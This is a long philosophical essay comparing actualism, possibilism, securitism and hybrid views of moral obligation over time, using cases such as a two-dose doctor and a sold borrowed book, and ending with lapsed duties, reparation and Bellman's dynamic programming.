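Goldman also tries to explain why possibilism is attractive. She imagines a morally ideal agent, who would do no wrong in any circumstances. To find this agent's obligations, we identify the right act in each of the last choices the agent could face, then work backwards, assuming that the agent would always choose rightly later. (Decision theorists use a similar procedure, called sophisticated choice, but apply it to the choices an agent would actually make.) For the ideal agent, Goldman's principles agree with possibilism. She concludes that possibilism describes the obligations we would have if we were morally ideal, and that her own theory describes the obligations we actually have.

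A possibilist need not accept this division of labour. The ideal agent and the doctor can both give A on both days, and possibilists base obligations on that shared ability. Goldman bases them on how each agent would use the ability, which differs between the two.

Jordan Howard Sobel independently developed a similar view, also in 1976. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers complete courses of action, which he calls lives. A life is securable if the agent can do something immediately that would in fact lead her to live it. Roughly, an act ought to be done if it belongs to the best securable life. On Monday, the doctor can secure A-B or B-B, but not A-A. B-B is the better of the two she can secure, so she ought to begin with B.

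### Obligations relative to a set of options

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), accept some of the conflicting obligations that Goldman and Sobel tried to avoid. They evaluate an option by what would be the case if the agent took it, including whatever she would go on to do. They allow options of any duration and make every obligation relative to a set of options.

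If we compare the doctor's four courses of treatment, she ought to give A on both days. If we compare the two doses she could give on Monday, she ought to give B. Jackson and Pargetter accept both conclusions, so they deny that the doctor's obligation to give A on both days implies an obligation to give A on Monday. They therefore reject the principle that an obligation to do two things implies an obligation to do each.

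They think incompatible obligations are a problem only if they come from the same set of options. Like defenders of ranked obligations, they deny that the doctor faces a dilemma, because if she gave A on both days, she would have no obligation to begin with B.

But the doctor still has to choose Monday's dose, and Jackson and Pargetter's view leaves open whether she should follow the obligation that concerns both days or the one that concerns only Monday.

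Critics have also pointed out that grouping options together can give strange results. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home. Going to work is best and killing is worst, but if he didn't gamble, he would kill. If we compare gambling with not gambling, he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work. Jackson and Pargetter can correctly reply that he ought to go to work when we compare all three options, but he still needs to know which comparison to rely on. The natural answer is the one that includes everything he can do. For the doctor, that would be the comparison of all four courses, on which she ought to begin with A, as possibilists say.

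### The worst outcome and the best advice

The main objection to possibilism is that it implies people can be obligated to do things that would lead to the worst outcome. Possibilists have to say that the doctor ought to begin with A even if mixing the drugs would kill the patient.

Possibilists can answer, as Feldman does, that the doctor departs from her obligation only on Tuesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Greenspan and Zimmerman also appeal to conditional obligations. People who feel that the doctor ought to begin with B may be thinking of what she ought to do given that she would follow A with B.

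This may explain the intuition, but the doctor still has to choose a drug on Monday. The possibilist has to say that she ought, without qualification, to choose the drug that will in fact lead to her patient's death.

A related objection concerns advice. Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend whether to agree to review the paper, and the friend can see that she would never do it. The friend should surely tell her to decline. If that is the right advice, it seems she ought to decline.

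Feldman can reply that the best advice may be false. Procrastinate won't write the review whatever her friend says, so the friend does best by advising her to decline, even though Procrastinate herself can bring about something better. Erik Carlson gave the same reply in 1995.

Feldman shows that we can't infer what someone ought to do from what others ought to tell her. His theory also explains why the two can differ, since the worlds in which Procrastinate writes the review are accessible to her but not to her friend. But in his example of the child who always does the opposite of what he is told, advice to turn left works only because the child misunderstands the situation or defies the adviser, whereas Procrastinate's friend need not deceive or manipulate her. The friend could explain everything, including her ability to write the review, and still sensibly recommend that she decline.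 This doesn't refute Feldman, but it makes it harder to believe that the recommendation is false.

Christopher Woodard (2009) compares moral choices with choices about self-interest. In his example, Smith would benefit most from buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but she is somewhat afraid of flying and would not board the plane if she bought the ticket. Woodard thinks buying the ticket is clearly not in her interest. If her likely behaviour matters here, it is hard to see why it shouldn't matter in moral cases.

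Zimmerman replies that possibilists can treat the two kinds of case alike, because Smith has the same control over whether she boards the plane in both. He may be right, but then he has to say that, as a matter of prudence, Smith ought to buy a ticket she won't use. Philosophers of rational choice disagree about such cases, so Woodard's comparison will persuade only those who share his intuition about the ticket.

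Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson (2019) object that possibilism doesn't require people to take precautions against their own faults. Apathetic Andy can play video games tonight or read the philosopher Peter Singer, and tomorrow he can give his spare money to charity. Playing games and then giving would be exactly as good as reading and then giving, but he will give only if he reads first. Possibilists have to say he is permitted to play games, because one of the best courses open to him begins that way. Actualists say he ought to read.

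The doctor is in Andy's position if she could ask a colleague to check Tuesday's dose, with no downside, and would give A twice only if she asked. The best course of treatment needs no check, so possibilism permits her not to ask. This seems a more serious problem than the verdict about Procrastinate, because an agent who takes precautions is making sure that she follows the best course rather than giving up on it.

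### Bad character as an excuse

The corresponding objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. On this view, Procrastinate has no obligation to agree to the review, because she wouldn't write it, but a more conscientious professor with the same ability and time would have to agree.

Goldman anticipated this objection and denied that actualists must accept people as they are. One example is a student from a very conservative small town who doubts the values she grew up with. She can't change them just by deciding to, but she could change them by attending a large liberal university instead of the small religious college her parents prefer. Goldman holds that she ought to attend the university if doing so would improve how she acts later in life. On this view, we have to allow for a fault only as long as we can't correct it.

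A teacher is harder to excuse if she would fail to grade her students' papers because she has already decided not to. Goldman suggests treating decisions, as well as acts, as steps in a course of action. The teacher ought first to decide to grade the papers, then take them home, then grade them. If she makes the wrong decision but can still reconsider, she ought to change her mind. She ought to take home some books and do research instead only if she has no further opportunity to reconsider and nothing she could do would make her grade the papers.

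Goldman adds that a person can fulfil all her obligations and still have a weak character, because character includes what we would do in other circumstances. The teacher would have watched television if she had taken the papers home, and this is a fault in her character even on an evening when she takes the books home instead and works hard.

The objection is much stronger when the act actualists recommend is terrible. Suppose a murderer can refrain from killing anyone both today and tomorrow. If he killed one person today, he would kill no one tomorrow, but if he killed no one today, he would kill ten people tomorrow. The simple version of actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

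Goldman considers a similar case, in which a man is robbing an old woman's pawnshop when a family of six comes in. Unless he murders her immediately, she will call for help, the family will respond, and he will kill all six. Goldman points out that actualism doesn't include a theory of value, so it can be combined with one that counts a murder committed now as infinitely bad and a future murder as only finitely bad. On that theory, the robber ought not to kill the woman. But Goldman recognises that the theory may look artificial and doesn't rely on it. She accepts that he objectively ought to kill the woman, although doing so may be subjectively wrong because he would be weighing a certain murder against merely probable ones.

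She also argues for this conclusion. She thinks few people would deny that the robber ought to knock the woman unconscious if that would stop him from killing the family. But if his future murders give him a reason to hit her, it is hard to explain why they give him no reason at all to kill her.

This is a good argument against someone who agrees that the robber ought to hit her, but a possibilist needn't agree. On possibilism he ought to do neither, because he can leave the shop without hurting anyone. He ought to hit her given that he would otherwise kill six people, but he could avoid killing them. It is hard to believe that he ought to commit one murder only to stop himself from committing others, when he could refrain from all of them.

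### What a present intention can secure

In 1978 Goldman revised her theory after considering choices that an agent makes at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a driver in a tunnel, behind a slow truck, where it is illegal to change lanes. There are four things the driver can do, ranked here from best to worst:

1. Stay in her lane and not accelerate.
2. Change lanes and accelerate.
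3. Change lanes without accelerating, which disrupts traffic more.
4. Accelerate without changing lanes, which makes her hit the truck.

In fact she is going to change lanes without accelerating. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems she ought to accelerate. Since she isn't going to accelerate, it seems she ought to stay in her lane. But if she did both, she would hit the truck.

Goldman concluded that we should compare complete combinations of simultaneous acts, rather than hold fixed what an agent is freely doing at the moment we are assessing. The driver ought to stay in her lane and not accelerate, since she would do both if she wanted to.

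Her revised account of ability extends this to later acts. An agent ought to follow the best of the courses that she would follow if she now wanted to. The agent's later acts remain fixed only if wanting now to act differently would not change them.

This removes one of the least attractive excuses that actualism allowed. Suppose Procrastinate would agree to the review only as part of a plan to harm the student by breaking her promise. But if she decided now to agree and write the review, she would do both. On Goldman's 1976 principle, applied to her acts alone, she ought to decline, because she wouldn't write the review if she agreed. On the 1978 theory, she ought to agree and write it, and her malice doesn't excuse her because she can change her plan now.

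Philosophers now use "securitism" for views that limit an agent's options in this way. The table shows what each theory implies for two doctors. Neither would in fact give A again on Tuesday after giving it on Monday. Resolving on Monday to give A twice would not change what the weak doctor does on Tuesday. The malicious doctor would carry out such a resolution if made, but would in fact start with A only to ruin the treatment.

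| What she ought to give on Monday | Weak doctor | Malicious doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | A | A |
| Goldman's 1976 principle | B | B |
| Securitism | B | A |

The securitist's verdicts seem right to me in both cases, because the malicious doctor only needs to change her mind, whereas the weak doctor already has the right intention and no further change of mind would help.

Douglas Portmore developed the best-known form of securitism in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). He replaced Goldman's condition about wanting with one about intentions and background attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Roughly, a course of action is "scrupulously securable" if the agent can now have certain intentions and permissible attitudes, and would follow the course if she had them.

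The intention needn't describe the whole course of action. A new graduate student can't yet intend to write about an idea she hasn't studied, but she may have intentions now that would lead to her finishing a doctorate. The attitudes have to be permissible because we shouldn't require people to deceive themselves. Suppose it's two o'clock, and Doug will eat a healthy meal at six, rather than pizza, only if he comes to believe, irrationally, that his life depends on it. He has no obligation to acquire that belief, so at two o'clock he has no obligation to eat the healthy meal at six.

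Portmore evaluates complete courses of action first. A single act is permissible if it belongs to a permissible course that the agent can secure. He therefore keeps the principle that Jackson and Pargetter reject.

Securitists hold the remaining future acts fixed because the agent's present intentions can't affect them in the required way. They compare these acts to what other people will do, as Goldman did, but only in the cases where the comparison is most convincing.

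### Obligations that change when the time comes

Jacob Ross (2012) objects that securitism can prescribe a future act that will be wrong when the time comes. In a case similar to his, Sally has an excellent character, but Satanists will kidnap and corrupt her. In five years, she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. She can intend now to kill no one then, but that intention would have no effect. The only relevant intentions that would be effective are to kill exactly one person or to kill exactly two.

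On Portmore's view, the best course Sally can now secure includes killing one person in five years, so as of now she ought to kill one person then. When the time comes, she will be able to secure killing no one, and she ought to kill no one. Ross thinks she never has an obligation to kill.

He agrees that, at each time, an agent should do the best she can while holding fixed what isn't up to her at that time. But he thinks the best course Sally can secure now determines what she ought to do later only insofar as her later intentions will make no difference. Whether she kills someone in five years' time will depend on her intentions then. So we should judge the killing by what she can secure at that time, and she ought to kill no one.

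The same problem can arise with the doctor. Suppose that only A is available on Monday, and that she has to give it. Whatever she resolves on Monday, she won't give A again on Tuesday. But if she resolves to give nothing on Tuesday, she will give nothing, which would be better for the patient than B. On Portmore's view, she ought, as of Monday, to give nothing on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she ought to give A. On Ross's view, the dose she gives on Tuesday depends on what she intends that day, so even as of Monday she ought to give A on Tuesday.

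A defender of securitism can reply that Sally can do nothing now to ensure that she won't kill anyone, and that Ross concedes too much to possibilism. But an obligation now to kill one person later would not help Sally. She could use the prediction to prepare, for example by arranging for someone to restrain her, without accepting that she ought to kill. On Ross's view, she can take the prediction into account when choosing now, but her later choice is still judged separately.

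In *Moral Obligations*, Timmerman and Cohen raise a different problem, which they think affects Ross as well as Portmore. Gamer Gabi has $500 and was planning to buy a games console tomorrow. If she still has the money tomorrow, she will be able to use it to save three people's lives. But no intention she can form today would lead her to do so, and she would buy the console instead. She knows this, so she buys the console today to avoid doing anything wrong.

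If Gabi's obligations depend only on what she can secure now, her plan succeeds. It would be wrong to buy the console tomorrow, but it is permissible to buy it today. If buying it today would also make the three deaths painless, she ought to do so. Yet she could save all three people by keeping the money today and deciding tomorrow to use it for them.

Securitism therefore still allows bad character as an excuse when a person's selfishness would persist whatever they now resolved to do, though it rules out excuses based on an intention they can now change.

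### A moral ought and a practical ought

Timmerman and Cohen think that no theory with a single ought can handle Gabi's case. They defend a "hybrid" approach with two oughts. It resembles the view that ranks obligations as primary and secondary, but it also specifies which ought should guide action.

In one version, which they call Single Obligation Hybridism, an agent's only moral obligation is to follow the best course she can, as possibilists say. A practical ought, rather than this obligation, guides her choice. It concerns what she has most reason to do among the things her present intentions can ensure. If she can't ensure fulfilling her moral obligation, she practically ought to take the option that involves the least wrongdoing among those she can ensure.

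Gabi is morally obliged to keep the money and save three lives. But if buying the console today would make the deaths painless, she has most practical reason to buy it today. She still can't claim to have acted well if she does, because she has failed to meet her moral obligation. Similarly, the weak doctor is morally obliged to begin with A but has most practical reason to begin with B. We hold none of her future free acts fixed when we judge her moral obligation, but when we judge what she has most practical reason to do, we hold fixed those that her present intentions can't change.

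Under their other version, Dual Obligations Hybridism, an agent has two moral obligations. She should act on the first, which depends on what she can ensure now. The second depends on what she would have been obliged to do if she had always fulfilled obligations of the first kind. If the weak doctor had acted better before, she might now have a stronger character and be able to ensure that she gives A twice. In that case she has an obligation of the second kind to give A twice, although she shouldn't act on it today.

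In this version, an agent's past errors affect whether her future errors excuse her. An unreliable doctor still has the more demanding obligation only if her unreliability is her own fault. Timmerman and Cohen illustrate the difference with an imaginary person who comes into existence as an adult with a vicious character. She has never done anything wrong, so Dual Obligations Hybridism requires no more of her than what she can ensure, while Single Obligation Hybridism still requires her to take the best course she can.

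The version with a moral and a practical ought is simpler. But if "obligation" means what an agent ought to do all things considered, Timmerman and Cohen's practical ought seems to fit that meaning better than their moral obligation does. They judge the doctor by the possibilist's standard but agree with the securitist about which drug to give first.

In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman again defend hybridism and argue that it fits best with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its consequences.

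### When failure is only likely

In real life, a doctor is rarely certain to fail. Suppose that if she gives A on Monday, there is a probability *p* that she will give B on Tuesday, but if she gives B on Monday, she will certainly give B again. Starting with A has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) and starting with B has a value of 7, so starting with A is better only if *p* is below 0.3.

The earlier threshold of 10/17 was higher because the doctor was then as likely to give the wrong drug after B as the right one after A. Here B-B is a safe alternative, so she must be more reliable for A-A to be worth trying.

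The threshold also depends on how good or bad each outcome is. If mixing the drugs were worth −100 instead of 0, starting with A would be worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which would be better than B only if *p* were below about 0.027. If mixing were still worth 0 but B-B were worth only 1, starting with A would be better as long as *p* was below 0.9.

*Probabilism* uses this dependence on stakes to explain why people's intuitions conflict. Stella has to decide whether to give Bob a course of two injections. Both together will cure him, one alone will harm him, and without any he will stay ill. If a single injection would kill him, and being ill is not much worse than being cured, most people will think she shouldn't begin unless she is going to finish. If Bob will die tomorrow without the full course, he has little to lose, and it seems she ought to begin. Actualism fits the first judgment and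 possibilism fits the second, but neither fits both if Stella would in fact not give the second injection.

Cohen and Timmerman base their denial of such facts on Helen Steward's idea that when we act freely, we settle a question that was previously open. If it were already true that Stella would withhold the second injection, that question would be settled, and she would not withhold it freely. On their theory, an agent ought at any time to perform the free act with the highest expected value among those immediately open to her. The acts immediately open to her are basic acts, such as decisions, which she doesn't perform by doing something else.

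On this view, the original case of the doctor is impossible. If it is certain that she will give B on Tuesday, she isn't free to give A that day, and she can't be obliged to do what she can't do. She ought to begin with B because she can't give A on Tuesday, not because her bad character excuses her from a duty she could fulfil. If *p* is less than 1, she may be able to give A on both days, and whether she ought to begin with A depends on the expected values.

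Probabilists can also answer the objection about the worst outcome. If *p* is 0.2, the doctor ought to begin with A, and her patient may end up with nothing. But he may also gain 10, which makes the risk worthwhile. Possibilists tell her to begin with A even when her patient is certain to gain nothing.

The theory depends on the controversial claims that determinism is false and that the future doesn't yet exist. Cohen and Timmerman say they would find some form of hybridism most plausible if there were facts about what people would freely do.

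Their answer to the objection about bad character also seems incomplete. It works when the doctor is certain to fail, because she then lacks the relevant ability. But if *p* is 0.4, she may still be able to give A on both days, and probabilists say she ought to begin with B because its expected value is higher, 7 instead of 6. A more reliable doctor with the same ability would have to begin with A. The less reliable doctor still escapes this obligation because of her character, as she would under actualism. Probabilists can say the risk isn't worth taking, but actualists can defend Procrastinate's refusal in much the same way.

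The calculation does give her a reason to make herself more reliable. Suppose she could ask a colleague to check Tuesday's dose, which would reduce *p* from 0.4 to 0.2. Beginning with A would then be worth 8 instead of 6, making it better than beginning with B. If the burden of asking is less than 1 on the same scale, she ought to ask and then begin with A.

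## Does a broken obligation lapse or leave a debt?

If our obligations always follow the best course still open to us, we seem able to escape a duty by making it impossible. A debtor who spends the money he owes can't repay it on time, so on Feldman's theory he has no obligation to. This difficulty doesn't show in the doctor's case, because nobody wants her to give A on Tuesday after a dose of B. Southwood's *"The Thing To Do" Implies "Can"* illustrates it with a man who borrows a friend's first edition of Newton's *Principia* and burns it out of spite. He can't return the book, but it seems absurd to conclude that he has no obligation to.

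### The sold book

Haji, in *Obligation, Responsibility, and History*, answers this complaint with a more ordinary case. On Monday you borrow a valuable book from Fred and promise to return it by Friday morning. On Wednesday you are short of cash, so you sell it. Haji uses Feldman's definition of obligation. Until the sale you can return the book by Friday, and you ought to. After the sale you can't, so that obligation lapses. But you had it until then and did not satisfy it, so you have done wrong. You also have new obligations, such as to apologise, make reparation or try to get the book back.

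On Monday you had a remote obligation, which is an obligation at one time to do something at a later time. Goldman's two dates allow for such obligations, and Zimmerman wrote about them in *Remote Obligation* (1987). They make the sale itself a breach. On Wednesday morning, you return the book by Friday in all the best worlds accessible to you. You can't return it in any world where you sell it for good on Wednesday, so you don't sell it in any of the best worlds. So on Wednesday morning you ought not to sell the book, even though selling it would end your duty to return it.

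The exception is when selling the book is part of the best course. If you could pay for a child's urgent medicine only by selling the book, you ought to have sold it. On Feldman's theory, your all-things-considered obligation to return it ended when the child fell ill.

On Haji's view, one of your new duties is to try to recover the book, even though your duty to return it to Fred has lapsed, because you may be able to try without being able to recover it in the sense that obligation requires. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe might dial the right numbers by luck, but Haji thinks this ability is too tenuous to oblige them to open it. Similarly, you may be able to telephone the buyer but not, in the required sense, to get the book back. If the buyer would readily sell it back at a price you can afford, you still have the duty to return it.

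### When the wrong happens

In Haji's case, the agent does wrong on Wednesday, although the promise was about Friday. Similarly, Matt does wrong when he misses his plane. It can be hard to say when an agent went wrong if the duty became impossible gradually, and this question is the title of another of Zimmerman's papers, *Where did I go wrong?* (1990).

In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) discusses a student who has promised to hand in a paper by nine in the morning and goes to the cinema the night before. Suppose the paper would take her ten hours. She can still finish it if she starts by eleven at night, so seeing an early film breaks no obligation. If she hasn't started by eleven, she breaks her remote obligation at that moment, perhaps while asleep. She does wrong because she needed to start by then, though it may seem strange that she can do wrong by doing nothing in particular.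 We can still criticise her whole evening as careless.

### Whether the old duty really ends early

Someone who thinks the ideal plan still binds you will say that your obligation to return Fred's book lasts until Friday morning, whether or not you can return it. Haji replies that everyone has to accept that obligations expire. If the book was due at nine and it is now 9:32, you are no longer obligated to return it by nine, even if you are holding it, because you can't. If inability ends the obligation after the deadline, Haji sees no reason why it can't end it before.

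A critic could reply that the deadline is part of what you promised and the sale is not, so the obligation ends at nine for a reason that doesn't apply on Wednesday. Vranas has an argument that meets this reply. In his example, you have promised to return a rare book to a friend by nine, but you left it in a distant country yesterday. At 8:30 someone offers to sell you the only other copy, at a price you can easily afford. Your friend would be miserable without a copy and would hardly mind which one she got. Clearly you ought to buy the second copy and give it to her by nine. If the original obligation were still in force, you would also be obliged to give her the first copy by nine, and Vranas thinks you clearly don't have both obligations.

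Defenders of two oughts may not find this evident. They can say that you ideally ought to give her the first copy but actually ought to give her the second. But they then concede the practical point, because only the obligation to give her the second copy can guide you at 8:30.

Vranas also considers what people naturally say. A man has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine, but he boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. If he calls her at 8:57, she may well say, "But you ought to be here by nine!" Vranas points out that she could equally say "But you ought to be here!" at 9:01, when he clearly has no obligation to arrive by nine. She is probably blaming him, or saying what would have been fitting. If he asks what he should do now, she is more likely to tell him to come back as soon as he can.

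Some experimental evidence supports this reading. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment in which participants judged that an agent ought to do something he couldn't do, but only when the act was a moral obligation and he was to blame for the inability. If participants were simply using "ought" for a duty that survives inability, their judgment should not depend on blame. But the results also fit the view that inability ends a duty only when the agent is not responsible for the inability. Haji's second version of the book case, in which Rollo steals the book from you on Wednesday, reads it and burns it, counts against that view. You are as unable to return the book as if you had sold it, so if the theft ends your obligation, it is hard to see how being to blame for selling it could preserve the obligation.

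Southwood's answer to the burnt *Principia* leaves open whether "ought" implies "can". He distinguishes the question of what we ought to do, which we answer by forming a belief, from the question of what to do, which we answer by forming an intention. Nobody can sensibly ask whether to kiss his wife yesterday or, for the same reason, whether to return a book that no longer exists. So returning it can't be "the thing to do", even if in some sense the man still ought to return it. This seems to give the critic everything that matters. We can still say that the man ought to return the book, as long as we don't offer this as advice.

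The end of an obligation does not clear anyone of having broken it. Vranas (2018) points out in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* that we also lose obligations by satisfying them. If you have to call someone by midnight and you call at four, you no longer have that obligation at five. You could call again, but you can no longer affect whether you call by midnight, because you already have. So you can be left with no obligation to do what you promised whether you kept the promise or broke it, but what you may owe afterwards depends on which you did.

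### Where the new duties come from

On Feldman's theory, you ought to apologise to Fred after the sale if you apologise in all the best worlds still accessible to you. This doesn't explain what makes the worlds with an apology better. They might be better because of the apology's effects. For example, Fred will feel less insulted and trust you again, and other people will go on lending books. But if Fred is indifferent to apologies and nobody else will hear of the sale, a ranking based only on effects may give you no reason to apologise.

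W. D. Ross grounded the duty of reparation in the past act. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, explains Ross's theory through the idea that an act can suit an aspect of the agent's situation more or less well. Suppose you have gratuitously insulted Bert. Apologising in person may suit this fact best, or flowers with a remorseful card may suit it equally well. A brief apology on his answering machine is less suitable, a new television would be too much, and a letter repeating the insults would be too little. An act is prima facie obligatory if it suits one aspect of the situation better than any alternative does, and obligatory overall if it suits the whole situation best. If you can't both make reparation to Bert and keep a promise to someone else, which takes precedence varies from case to case.

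Theories of directed duties cover the victim's position in more detail. A directed duty is one we owe to someone in particular, and *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* explains that a person who violates such a duty wrongs someone as well as doing wrong. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, contrasts a promise to help Stephanie move house with the duty not to cut down redwoods for fun, which we may not owe to anybody. If Jonker breaks his promise, Stephanie is the proper person to receive an apology and redress, and she can accept the apology and forgive him. Other people may criticise him, but they can't accept the apology or forgive him on her behalf. In Jonker's view, he has injured her partly by failing to show that he takes proper account of her interests, and an apology addressed to her comes as close as anything can to correcting that failure.

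The legal philosopher John Gardner gave a different explanation, which he called the continuity thesis. He distinguished a primary obligation, which a court may enforce by injunction before anyone commits the wrong, from the secondary obligation of reparation that follows it. He argued that the reasons for the primary obligation survive the breach and support the secondary one. You had to return Fred's book because he had an interest in having it, and he still has that interest after the sale, so if you can't give him the book, you should give him the nearest thing to it. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) defends the thesis against critics who say it neglects the role of wrongdoing in justifying reparation.

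The continuity thesis works better for compensation than for apology. If Rollo steals the book through no fault of yours, Fred's interest in having it is the same as if you had sold it, and you may have the same reason to find him another copy. But you have nothing to apologise for. As Vranas says about people who miss appointments because of accidents, "I am sorry you had to wait" can express regret without admitting any wrong. So your reason to replace the book may carry over from the promise, but you have a reason to apologise only if you sold it.

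### When repair does slightly less good

These accounts are easiest to compare when another act would do more good than repair. Suppose you have £100 left from the sale. You could buy Fred a replacement, which would benefit him by 10, or give the money to a stranger, who would benefit by 11. You have never wronged the stranger, and the choice has no other effects.

If we rank worlds only by benefit, you ought to give the money to the stranger rather than replace Fred's book. On Ross's view, your past wrong counts in favour of replacing the book, and an extra benefit of 1 hardly seems enough to outweigh it. A theory of directed duties also favours replacing the book, because the money would repay a debt to Fred but would only be a gift to the stranger. This seems right. If someone had sold our book, most of us would not think that a slightly better use for the money excused him from replacing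 it.

Feldman's definition can also give this result, because it doesn't specify how to rank worlds. Accessible worlds include the past, so a ranking can distinguish a world where you repair a wrong from one where you leave it unrepaired. If repairing this wrong has value *r*, replacing the book is worth 10 + *r*, which is more than 11 if *r* is greater than 1. If the money would save the stranger's life, giving it to him would be worth much more than 11, and you should probably do that. Fred would then have to wait for his replacement, as he would on Ross's view.

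But *r* no longer helps if we change the case. Suppose that two strangers have also sold borrowed books, and that with your £100 they could both replace them. The two owners would benefit by 5 each. Spending the money on Fred is worth 10 + *r*, and giving it to the strangers is worth 10 + 2*r*, because they would repair two wrongs. The ranking now favours leaving your own wrong unrepaired so that other people can repair theirs. On a directed view, you owe Fred the replacement and are not responsible for the strangers' debts.

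A supporter of Feldman could use a separate ranking for each agent, in which only that agent's own wrongs count. The ranking would then favour Fred again. It would also have to change if Fred told you to give the money to the strangers, since a creditor can usually release a debtor. With enough such adjustments, the ranking will agree with the directed view in every case. But we would then be constructing the ranking from our beliefs about what you owe Fred, so it could not explain why you owe it.

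Feldman's theory is compatible with duties of reparation but doesn't explain them. This is less damaging than it sounds, because he never claimed to say what makes one world better than another. But "do the best you still can" is incomplete advice for someone who has wronged another person, because she also needs to know how much it matters that she herself makes amends.

The same division appears in debates about historical injustice. *A path to repair of the past* (2015) distinguishes a forward-looking duty to improve the lives of the worst off from a backward-looking duty to repay a debt. It also raises the problem that the wrongdoers may be dead, which matters much more for the backward-looking duty.

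### Castañeda and Feldman on reparation

Duties of reparation also create a problem for the logic of obligation. Suppose you ought to compensate Fred for selling his book. You can't compensate him for selling it unless you sold it. If an obligation to do something is also an obligation to do whatever that entails, it follows that you ought to have sold the book.

Hector-Neri Castañeda, whose criticism of act utilitarianism had prompted Feldman's theory, debated the paradox of moral reparation with him in 1989. Castañeda's solution distinguishes an obligation's "deontic focus", the act it demands, from its "deontic circumstances", the facts it takes as given. In "you ought to compensate Fred for selling his book", the compensation is the focus and the sale is a circumstance. The "ought" applies only to the focus, so it does not follow that you ought to have sold the book. Castañeda thought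 a logic built on this distinction would give Feldman's theory an excellent basis.

Feldman replied in the same volume of *Philosophical Studies*. Whatever he argued there, his 1986 definitions already block part of the paradox. Before the sale, your obligation to compensate Fred is only conditional, so it implies nothing about whether you ought to sell. After the sale, the obligation is unconditional, and the paradox returns unless we add Zimmerman's requirement, which Haji also accepts, that the agent be able to refrain.

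With that requirement, both approaches handle compensation after the sale, but they may differ about wrongs still to come. Suppose it is Tuesday and you are going to sell the book on Wednesday, though you could keep it. If you warned Fred, he could copy his notes from the margins. Castañeda's distinction lets us treat the sale as a circumstance in "you ought to warn Fred about the sale", even though you can still prevent it. On Feldman's theory you can't take the sale as given, so your obligation to warn Fred stays conditional, like the doctor's obligation to order a second dose of B. The distinction between focus and circumstance therefore prevents the bad inference, but it doesn't settle which facts an agent may take as given when deciding what to do.

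### Blame, debt and precaution

Critics of the view that duties lapse often fear that it lets wrongdoers off. Vranas replies that everyone must accept that there are some ways to get rid of a duty. For example, a student could end her obligation to hand a paper to her professor by killing him. The issue is whether she can get rid of it "without residue". At least three things may remain, together or separately: blame, a debt to the victim, and a reason to guard against doing the same again.

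The case of the man on the plane to Seattle shows that blame can remain without a debt. Suppose the woman calls to cancel the wedding just after he boards. Vranas holds that he is still blameworthy for boarding, because he knew at 8:30 that he was obligated to be in Boston at nine. But he doesn't have to compensate her for missing a wedding that she called off. If she instead turns up and he humiliates her by not being there, he has more to answer for. Vranas explains this by the worse consequences of boarding the plane, without supposing that the obligation to be in Boston lasted until nine.

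A debt can also remain when no one is to blame. An example in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, involves someone who takes peaches, innocently believing they are free to anyone, and bakes them into pies. The farmer then asks for payment. The baker can't return the peaches, but he has to compensate her.

The reason to guard against repeating an error depends on the risk of another one. If the doctor gave B on Monday because the two bottles look alike, she has a reason to label them before she treats anyone else. She would have the same reason if she had caught the mistake before it harmed anyone. If she retires on Tuesday evening, she no longer has this reason, but she may still owe Monday's patient an apology.

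Feldman's theory can account for blame, since it implies that the doctor violated an obligation on Monday. It can also account for her debt to the patient if we rank worlds suitably. It has more trouble with precautions. If she can't reliably tell the bottles apart, labelling them is part of the best course open to her, so she ought to do it. But if she gave B out of carelessness that she could overcome, the theory doesn't require her to label the bottles or ask a colleague to check Tuesday's dose, even if Monday's error is strong evidence that she will make another.

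## Should a plan bind after a departure from it?

A doctor who may make another mistake needs to know both the best doses and what to do if she departs from them. Decision theorists and game theorists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly by asking what is rational given what an agent wants, rather than what is moral. Most of them think the agent should choose the best option still open to her. The main dissenters, who defend "resolute" choice, hold that a rational agent will sometimes carry out an earlier plan even though she would now do better to drop it.

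### Policies that cover mistakes

The mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method for solving problems that require several decisions in turn. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) first used "policy" for any sequence of decisions, which here counts as a plan. We could find the best sequence by listing them all and comparing the results, but the list soon becomes too long even for a computer. Bellman thought that listing them all also demanded more information than anyone needs. A rule that picks a decision for each state the system might be in is enough, and someone with such a rule need not work out today what she will decide tomorrow.

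His principle of optimality, which he repeated in his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*, is that whatever the first state and the first decision are, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that results. Let *f*<sub>N</sub>(*p*) be the best result the agent can get from state *p* with *N* decisions left, and let *T*<sub>k</sub>(*p*) be the state that follows if she makes decision *k*. Then:

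*f*<sub>N</sub>(*p*) = max<sub>k</sub> *f*<sub>N−1</sub>(*T*<sub>k</sub>(*p*))

We can therefore solve the last decision first and use its value to solve the one before. This is backward induction. In the two-day treatment it takes three steps:

1. On a Tuesday after A, another dose of A is worth 10 and B is worth 0. The doctor should give A, so this state is worth 10.
2. On a Tuesday after B, A is worth 0 and B is worth 7. She should give B, so this state is worth 7.
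3. On Monday, A leads to a state worth 10 and B to a state worth 7. She should begin with A.

The result is a policy, because we had to work out the best choice on Tuesday after either Monday dose before we could choose Monday's dose. If the doctor wrongly gives B on Monday, she already knows what to do on Tuesday. Feldman reaches the same three verdicts by comparing accessible worlds.

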